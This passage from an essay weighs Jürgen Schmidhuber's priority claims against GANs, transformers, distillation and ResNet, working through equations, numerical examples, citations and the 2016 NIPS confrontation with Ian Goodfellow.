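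The two systems also learn differently. In the 1990 system, the environment's reaction to the controller's actions was not known in advance, so the model had an extra output unit that learned to predict the model's own error. The controller learned to choose actions that activated this unit. A GAN's generator doesn't need an estimate of the error, because the correct label for its output is always 0. It can follow the gradient of the actual error back through the discriminator.

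| | Curiosity, 1990 | GAN, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| The first network produces | Actions | Patterns, such as images |
| The second network predicts | The next observation | Whether a pattern is real |
| The first network raises | A learned estimate of the second's error | The second's error on generated patterns |
| Real data enter as | The environment's reactions | Examples shown to the discriminator |
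| Purpose | Exploring an environment | Imitating a data set |

Curious controllers and GANs have very different purposes. A controller has failed if it settles on something nobody can predict, such as a coin toss, while a GAN has succeeded if its discriminator can only guess whether a sample is real.

In both the 1990 system and the GAN, one network raises the error that the other lowers, and Schmidhuber published this idea first. Calling the GAN a special case of the 1990 system is mathematically defensible, but someone who had only the 1990 design would still have had to think of using it to imitate a data set and work out where the data would enter the design. Andreas Maier divides the credit similarly, writing that Goodfellow's paper did not invent the broad idea of setting a generator against a predictor, but gave it a form that other researchers could reproduce and adopt.

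### Predictability minimization

Schmidhuber also presents predictability minimization, a 1991 method published in a journal in 1992, as an early example of adversarial networks. An encoder network turns each input into a short code, a list of numbers, and a predictor guesses each number from the others. The predictor learns to lower the error of its guesses, and the encoder learns to raise it. If the second number copied the first, the predictor could always guess it correctly, so the encoder has to change it. Ideally, knowing some of the numbers does not help in guessing the rest.

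The version of the GAN paper that Goodfellow's team posted in June 2014 did not mention this work. An anonymous reviewer brought it up when they submitted the paper to NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewer's comments, which NIPS published, include a neat account of the relationship. Predictability minimization takes complicated data and learns to turn them into independent numbers, while a GAN takes independent random numbers and learns to turn them into complicated data. Should the new method perhaps "be called 'inverse PM'?", the reviewer asked. (None of the three reviewers mentioned the curious controller.)

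The team disagreed in its reply, remarking that nearly all engineering involves competition between two forces of some kind. But the published version of *Generative Adversarial Nets* calls predictability minimization the most relevant earlier work on competing networks, and gives three differences:

- In a GAN, competition is the only training criterion. In predictability minimization it is an extra pressure on a network that has some other task.
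- Predictability minimization compares two single numbers. In a GAN, one network produces a rich pattern that becomes the other's input.
- A GAN is a minimax game, in which one side maximises what the other minimises. Predictability minimization just minimises an objective function.

The point about minimax is wrong, and Schmidhuber wrote his 2019 paper partly to correct it. His encoder maximises the same function that his predictor minimises. Goodfellow and his colleagues also weakened their own argument with their practical advice. Early in training, the discriminator easily identifies every fake and the generator's gradient almost vanishes, so they suggested that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead. If D is 0.01, this makes the slope 99 times as steep. But the two networks then no longer optimise one shared function, so a GAN trained this way isn't strictly a minimax game.

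Predictability minimization does differ from a GAN in what the networks exchange and in the reversal that the reviewer noticed. Its encoder breaks data down and doesn't produce any, and Schmidhuber concedes that no paper on the method proposed using it to generate data. It is related to the GAN, but less closely than the curious controller, which has one network that judges the other's outputs.

### Goodfellow and Schmidhuber in Barcelona

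The argument became public at NIPS in December 2016, during Goodfellow's two-hour tutorial on GANs. About an hour in, Schmidhuber asked from the audience if he could ask a question. He spoke for nearly three minutes about adversarial networks going back to 1992, then asked Goodfellow to comment on the similarities and differences. Bloomberg Businessweek's *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget* (2018) describes the exchange in detail.

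Goodfellow answered that Schmidhuber already knew his opinion from their emails. "I don't exactly appreciate the public confrontation," he added, and much of the audience applauded. He said he did not find the old work very similar and had explained why in a recent paper. Schmidhuber tried twice more before Goodfellow went back to his slides. Ruder (2016) joked in *Highlights of NIPS 2016* that researchers had better cite Schmidhuber "lest he interrupt your tutorial".

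The question was fair, but three minutes is a long time to interrupt someone else's lecture. The date of 1992 suggests it was about predictability minimization, which is the weaker of the two comparisons and had already been addressed by Goodfellow in print. By Schmidhuber's own rule, Goodfellow had done what a reinventor should, even if he got one of the differences wrong.

Goodfellow's account supports the view that he reinvented the idea independently. He told Bauman (2025), in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, that it came from an argument at a farewell party in Montreal in 2014. Fellow students wanted to judge generated images by checking statistics of their pixels, including every group of three. An image of 1,000 pixels has about 166 million such groups. Goodfellow suggested that a second network could learn which features to check. The others thought that training one network inside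 the training of another would be too hard. He went home, reused code from an earlier paper, and had recognisable handwritten digits within about an hour. Goodfellow has a stake in the dispute and was recalling events from eleven years earlier, but his account doesn't involve Schmidhuber's work in Munich, and there is no good evidence that he drew on it.

### A network that writes another network's weights

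The case for the transformer starts with a report of 26 March 1991. In an ordinary network, the weights stay fixed once training is over. Schmidhuber described a slow network, trained by gradient descent, that keeps changing the weights of a second, fast network while the system runs. For each input x, the slow network computes two lists of numbers. Researchers now call them the key k and the value v. It then updates the fast weights W and the fast network uses them:

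W(new) = W(old) + v ⊗ k

y = W(new) · x

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, a table of every number in v multiplied by every number in k. If v is a single number, the table is k multiplied by that number. To store the value 4 under the key (1, 0), the slow network adds (4, 0) to the fast weights. To store 8 under the key (0, 1), it adds (0, 8). The fast weights are now (4, 8). Reading them with (1, 0) gives 4 · 1 + 8 · 0 = 4, the value stored under that key.

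Transformers look things up by attention. For every token, which is a word or part of a word, the network computes a key, a value and a query. It compares the current query q with each key by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, and uses the resulting scores to weight the values. For the query (1, 0), the two keys above score 1 and 0, so the weighted sum is 4 · 1 + 8 · 0 = 4 again. The results agree because

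v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + … = (v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂ + …) q

The two sides differ only in where the brackets are. Attention, on the left, keeps all the pairs and compares the query with each, while the fast weight network, on the right, has already added the pairs together.

### What softmax changes

The 2017 transformer also passes the scores through softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. For the query (1, 0), the scores 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.73 and 0.27.

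| Query | Scores | Output without softmax | Output with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 4 | 5.08 |
| (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 8 | 4.48 |

Without softmax, doubling the query doubles the output, which in this example then equals the value stored under the other key. With softmax, the output always lies between the smallest and largest stored values, and scaling up the query gives more weight to the value whose key matches it best.

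This matters once the memory holds too many pairs to keep separate. Keys at right angles don't interfere with each other, but with two numbers per key, only two keys can be at right angles. Adding a third pair, with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 10, changes the fast weights to (10, 16), so the query (1, 0) now returns 10 instead of 4. A longer query, (10, 0), doesn't help, since it returns 100. With that same query, softmax attention returns 4.11, close to the right answer, because the best match gets nearly all the weight.

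But softmax makes it impossible to move the brackets, so the network has to keep every key and value and compare each new query with all of them. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons, and one of 2,000 tokens needs about two million. The fast weight memory stays the same size however long the text is.

### What the 2021 proof covers

Around 2020, several groups tried to avoid this extra computation with linear transformers. They replaced e^(k · q) with a product φ(k) · φ(q), where φ is a fixed function applied separately to the key and the query. This again allows the multiplications to be regrouped, and the divisor can be calculated from a running total of φ(k).

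Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that the core of linear transformers is the 1991 update "apart from normalisation", meaning the division that makes the attention weights add up to 1. Their equations also show two smaller differences. The 1991 network reads its memory with the input itself rather than a separately learned query, and it can pass the fast weights through an activation function, which has to be left out for the two to match.

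Schmidhuber is one of the three authors, but the derivation takes a few lines and anyone can check it. His group was also not the first to see the connection. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), also from his group, credits Jimmy Ba and colleagues, including Hinton, with showing in 2016 that attention without normalisation is equivalent to Schmidhuber's fast weight networks of the 1990s. The comparison therefore has support from someone with no wish to flatter Schmidhuber.

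The 1991 report also had precursors. Storing patterns as sums of outer products goes back at least to Karl Steinbuch in 1961, and the Hopfield network also does this. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge this but say that the earlier systems stored given patterns by a fixed rule, whereas the 1991 network learned what to store. That distinction is fair and important, but Schmidhuber's critics can draw the same kind of distinction between the 1991 network and the 2017 transformer.

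### From fast weights to the transformer

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Compared with the fast weight network, their design had:

- softmax attention, with a learned query;
- several attention "heads" in each layer, which look up different things in parallel;
- many stacked layers, with ordinary feedforward networks between the attention steps;
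- information about each token's position;
- a form that lets graphics chips process all the tokens of a training text at once.

They also showed that it worked on large translation tasks. Some of these parts had precedents. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had already used softmax attention to help recurrent networks translate, and Schmidhuber wrote of "internal spotlights of attention" in his 1993 paper on a recurrent version of fast weights. akmaier thinks the mathematical ancestry is "deeper than the standard citation trail suggests". He rejects both the view that transformers were simply invented in Munich in 1991 and the view that the report was only a vague precursor.

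That is about right. The 1991 report exactly specifies a method that matches unnormalised linear attention in all but small details. It does not contain softmax attention, which the 2017 paper used and most large language models still use. The example with three keys shows that the two kinds of attention differ in more than the names of their parts.

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) cites the 1997 LSTM paper but none of the fast weight reports. Its attention mechanism comes from Bahdanau's work on translation, and nothing suggests that Vaswani and his colleagues were building on Schmidhuber's work in Munich. They could have found the connection between fast weights and attention, which Ba and his colleagues had published eight months earlier, but the missing citation doesn't show that they did.

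The evidence of influence is stronger for work after 2020. Schlag and colleagues found a fault in the linear transformer by thinking of it as a memory that one network writes for another. If the memory holds 4 under a key and the network writes 6 under the same key, plain addition leaves 10. They had the network first read the old value and then write only the correction, which leaves 6 when the correction is applied in full. This is Widrow and Hoff's error-correcting rule from 1960, applied inside a network while it runs. Later researchers made the method fast enough for large models. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear used refined versions of it in most of their attention layers, with ordinary softmax attention in the rest.

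## Very deep networks: pre-training, LSTM and ResNet

In the 1980s, backpropagation worked for networks with a few layers but usually failed on deeper ones. The problem was worst in recurrent networks, because every time step adds to their depth. Sepp Hochreiter, Schmidhuber's first student, explained the failure in his diploma thesis of June 1991.

### An error signal over 100 steps

As the error signal travels backwards, each step multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of a unit's response. If the product is 0.9 at every step, only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of the signal is left after 100 steps, and the early weights hardly change. If the product is 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000-fold and the weights change erratically. The signal stays the same size only if the product is 1.0. It usually shrank, because the S-shaped response curve common at the time has a slope of at most 0.25.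 With weights of 1, ten steps leave no more than a millionth of the signal.

Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published an analysis of the same problem in 1994. Schmidhuber calls their results "essentially identical" to Hochreiter's. He also complains that Bengio kept citing only the 1994 paper, even after publishing jointly with Hochreiter.

The 1994 paper is easy to defend. Hochreiter's thesis was in German and had not appeared in a journal, and Bengio's team made a separate point, that if a recurrent network stores information robustly against noise, its gradients will vanish as a result. The later omissions are harder to excuse, because by then Bengio knew about the thesis. Others cited the problem the same way. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015), which introduced ResNet, credited vanishing gradients to two papers co-written by Bengio and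 did not mention Hochreiter's thesis.

### The history compressor

Six weeks before the date of the thesis, Schmidhuber had described a way to get around the problem by shortening the sequence. His "history compressor" is a stack of recurrent networks. The lowest network learns to predict its next input, then passes up only the inputs it failed to predict. The network above does the same with this shorter sequence. The stack loses no information if it also records when each unpredicted input arrived, because the lower network can regenerate the rest.

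If a sequence has 1,200 inputs and one in every hundred is a surprise, the second network receives only 12 inputs. An error signal that shrinks to 0.9 of its strength at each step keeps 28 percent of it over 12 steps and practically none over 1,200. Ordinary backpropagation can therefore train a classifier on the compressed sequence.

Schmidhuber reports that in 1993 the method solved a task that required linking events 1,200 steps apart. He bases his claim of "depth > 1000" on this result. Counting time steps as layers is fair for a recurrent network, but the supervised training had to span far fewer steps because the compression had removed the others.

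The compressor also depends on predictable input. If random symbols fill the gap between two important events, the compressor cannot predict them, so the sequence gets no shorter. Schmidhuber acknowledged in 2013 that LSTM could learn tasks that the compressor could not.

### Pre-training in 2006 and today

Training a network on unlabelled data before the actual task is now called pre-training. Hinton made it popular in 2006 with deep belief networks, which are stacks of feedforward layers. Each layer learned to model the activity of the layer below, and backpropagation then tuned the whole stack for a task such as recognising digits. According to Schmidhuber, the justification for this method, that each level reduces the number of bits needed to describe the level below, was essentially his own.

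Both methods use unsupervised training level by level, followed by supervised training. But a deep belief network works on a fixed input such as an image, and its upper layers receive a code for every input, not only for the surprising ones. Schmidhuber's working system came fifteen years earlier. His own 2013 timeline goes back further, to Dana Ballard's 1987 ideas about stacks of autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. The resemblance between the two methods is too general to show that Hinton got the idea from Schmidhuber's work.

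Today's language models resemble the compressor more specifically in that both learn by predicting what comes next. But the compressor used its predictions to decide which inputs to drop, while a language model keeps the whole text and applies what it has learned about language to other tasks. Prediction of this kind was also not new in 1991. The *Annotated History* itself cites a 1989 network by Nakamura and Shikano that predicted word categories. The phrase "the P in ChatGPT" reasonably points to a shared training goal, but it makes the 1991 report sound like the only origin of a practice that had several origins.

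### Collapsing one network into another

A stack of networks running at different speeds is awkward to use, so Schmidhuber also described how to merge it into one network. He gave the lower network extra output units and trained them to predict the hidden units of the higher network. He also kept training the lower network on its original task so that it would not lose that ability. Because the values of the higher network's hidden units rarely changed, the lower network had to learn to retain information for long periods to predict them.

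Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its present name in 2015. They trained a small "student" network to match the output probabilities of a large "teacher". If the teacher gives a photograph 0.9 for dog, 0.09 for wolf and 0.01 for car, those probabilities contain more information than the label "dog". They wanted a network that took less computation to run but kept most of the teacher's accuracy, whereas Schmidhuber wanted one that could retain information for longer.

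A closer match is FitNets, a 2014 method in which the student also learns to predict a hidden layer of the teacher. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber pointed out this likeness in *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015). DeepSeek's smaller models of 2025 are a looser match because they learned from text that a larger model had written.

Schmidhuber has a good claim to priority for training one neural network to imitate another, and akmaier reasonably counts the 1991 work as an ancestor of distillation. But Hinton and his co-authors credited a different influence, a 2006 paper from Rich Caruana's group, which had compressed a collection of models into a single network.

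### How LSTM keeps the signal alive

Hochreiter's thesis also contained the seed of a better remedy, a unit connected to itself with a weight of exactly 1.0. He and Schmidhuber developed it into LSTM, short for long short-term memory. In the 1997 version, a memory cell with content c changes like this:

c(t) = c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

Here g is the new content that could be added, and i is an input gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns to control. Because the old content is kept with a weight of 1, an error signal on this path is as strong after 1,000 steps as after ten. The gate protects the cell's content. In a text, for example, it could open at a quotation mark to store a 1, then stay shut for the next 500 letters.

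That cell has no way to clear itself when the quotation ends. In 1999 Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a forget gate, f:

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

In this version, the weight is no longer fixed at 1.0. If f is 0.99, about 37 percent of the signal remains after 100 steps and 0.004 percent after 1,000. The network has to learn to keep the gate close to 1, and Gers's team suggested starting it there.

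LSTM's influence is easy to trace because the people who used it called it LSTM. Google's 2016 paper on its translation system mentions it more than 50 times. Schmidhuber also cites a study of Google's data centres in which LSTM accounted for more than a quarter of the computing power used to run trained networks, compared with 5 percent for convolutional networks. Transformers later replaced it in most language work. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, notes that LSTMs still had trouble with very long-range dependencies in practice.

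### DanNet and AlexNet

Feedforward networks did not need pre-training either. In 2010 Dan Cireșan, a postdoc in Schmidhuber's group, trained deep networks on graphics chips with plain backpropagation. His error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, was 0.35 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for Hinton's pre-trained network of 2006. The result showed that a network could set the record without pre-training. Cireșan also distorted the training images to add variety, so the comparison isn't evidence that pre-training did harm.

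A year later the group switched to convolutional networks, and its system, DanNet, began to win contests.

| Date or deadline | Contest | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2011 | Chinese handwriting | DanNet |
| 6 August 2011 | Traffic signs | DanNet |
| 1 March 2012 | Outlining cells in brain images | DanNet |
| 10 September 2012 | Finding dividing cells in cancer tissue | DanNet |
| 30 September 2012 | ImageNet | AlexNet |

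On traffic signs, DanNet made about half as many errors as people and 68 percent fewer than the runner-up. On ImageNet, AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, made 41 percent fewer errors than the runner-up. ImageNet was a much broader test, with over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, which helps explain why most accounts date the breakthrough to AlexNet. Schmidhuber is right that the usual story leaves out sixteen months of victories by DanNet, a similar system.

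Krizhevsky and his co-authors knew the Swiss team's work, since they cited two of Cireșan's papers and compared their network's layout with his. In 2013 Schmidhuber wrote that groups in Toronto, at Stanford and at Google had "adopted" his team's networks. That is too strong, because his team and Krizhevsky's were both combining older parts: Fukushima's layout, backpropagation, and graphics chips, on which others had run convolutional networks in 2006.

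### Highway Networks and ResNet

The best ImageNet networks soon had 16 to 30 layers. Stacking more layers made them worse, even on the images they had trained on. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, tackled this in May 2015 by bringing LSTM's gates into feedforward networks. Each layer computes

y = T(x) · H(x) + C(x) · x

where H is an ordinary layer, the transform gate T controls how much of its output to use, and the carry gate C controls how much of the input to copy. For simplicity, they set C = 1 − T in their experiments:

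y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

The transform gates start nearly closed, so at first each layer mostly copies its input. On MNIST, a 100-layer Highway Network trained about as well as an ordinary ten-layer network, while ordinary networks got much worse as they grew deeper. A 900-layer Highway Network also trained without difficulty early on. These experiments tested whether such networks could train at all, and the team's tests on photographs used far fewer layers.

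Kaiming He's team at Microsoft published ResNet in December 2015. Its layers learn only a correction F, the "residual", to add to their input:

y = F(x) + x

Schmidhuber says that ResNets are like Highway Networks "whose gates are always open". To test this, suppose the input is 2 and the ordinary layer would output 0.5.

| Transform gate T | Carry gate C | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
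| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Only the last row is a ResNet. The Highway Networks that the team tested could not take this form because they set C = 1 − T, so opening one gate closes the other. With T fully open, the layer is an ordinary one, which both designs were meant to improve on. Schmidhuber's statement is correct for the general formula with two separate gates. akmaier repeats it as though opening the gates of a Highway Network gave "precisely" a residual connection, which is wrong when C = 1 − T.

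Like ResNet, the 1997 LSTM adds new content to old without scaling down the old, and in this respect it is closer to ResNet than the Highway Network is. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016) shows that a ResNet whose layers all share the same weights is a recurrent network, as LSTM is. Such a ResNet kept most of the accuracy of an ordinary one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

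### Do the gates matter?

A carry gate below 1 brings back Hochreiter's problem, because the direct path multiplies the signal by 1 − T at every layer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* by adding Highway-style gates to a 110-layer ResNet with 54 shortcuts. With the gates initially half open, the direct path would carry almost none of the signal (0.5⁵⁴), and the network failed to learn properly. In the best setting, the gates initially let about 99.75 percent through at each shortcut, so about 87 percent survived all 54, but each block added only 0.25 percent of its own output. This network's error on CIFAR-10 was 8.70 percent, compared with 6.61 percent without gates.

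Kaiming He's team was testing a rival's design inside its own network, though it searched for the best starting value of the gates. In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2017) compared 50-layer versions of both networks on ImageNet. Schmidhuber cites this comparison when he says that the two perform "roughly as well", but he and his coauthors called the experiments "preliminary" in the paper. Both teams' results may be right, because a 50-layer ResNet has only 16 shortcuts, so gates would weaken the signal much less than in a deeper network. Schmidhuber adds that gated layers do better on some algorithmic tasks.

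### What the ResNet team said and showed

Kaiming He and colleagues described Highway Networks as "concurrent with our work". They wrote that their own shortcuts, unlike those in Highway Networks, have no gates to learn and never close, and that Highway Networks had not shown gains in accuracy at extreme depth, such as over 100 layers. The remark about accuracy was fair. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, ResNet's error fell from 8.75 percent with 20 layers to 6.43 percent with 110. The Highway Network's error rose from 7.54 percent with 19 layers to 8.80 percent with 32, although the 32-layer network had only about half as many weights.

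The word "concurrent" is more doubtful, because it obscures who came first. The Highway paper had been out for seven months when the ResNet paper appeared, and Kaiming He's team cited it as one of two earlier reports of the problem ResNet was meant to solve. The team may well have started independently, since it had to have a network ready for the ImageNet contest that autumn, but it knew the earlier work by the time it published.

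ResNet's results on ImageNet were a large advance. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error from 27.9 to 28.5 percent without shortcuts, but lowered it from 27.9 to 25.0 percent with them. The deepest network had 152 layers. A combination of six networks won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57 percent, the share of images for which the right label was not among its five best guesses. The best figure from 2014 was 6.66 percent.

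In their 2015 ResNet paper, He and colleagues argued that vanishing gradients, the problem Hochreiter had identified, were unlikely to explain why deep networks trained badly, because another technique, batch normalisation, already kept the gradients from vanishing. But in 2016 they showed that ResNet's shortcut adds a 1 to the slope across any number of layers, so the gradient does not vanish even if the weights are tiny. LSTM's weight of 1.0 is based on the same reasoning, which supports Schmidhuber's case that the methods are related.

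Some independent reviewers accept Schmidhuber's claim that ResNet descends from LSTM. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) traces a path from LSTM's forget gate through Highway Networks to ResNet. *Astronomia ex machina* says that He's team took a highway network and simplified it. The 2015 ResNet paper gives a different derivation, which is that extra layers should do no harm if they can copy their input, so the network should make copying easy. Srivastava and his co-authors named LSTM as their inspiration for Highway Networks, but the link from Highway Networks to ResNet rests on similar equations, a citation and the order of publication.

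### Citations as evidence

In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) introduces the question by noting that the most cited scientific article of the century is about residual learning. He also relies on citations in the *Annotated History*, yet there he calls them "a highly questionable measure of true impact". In the "Miraculous Year", he calls publication counts and the h-index, which is calculated from citations, "silly measures".

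ResNet's citations show that many researchers found the paper useful, but not that it was based on Highway Networks, let alone on a thesis from 1991. If citations settled who deserves the credit, it would go to He's team. Schmidhuber told LeCun that a vote does not decide priority, and a citation count is much like a vote. Citations are better evidence for the influence of LSTM, because researchers are citing Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's own paper, often for a network they have used themselves.
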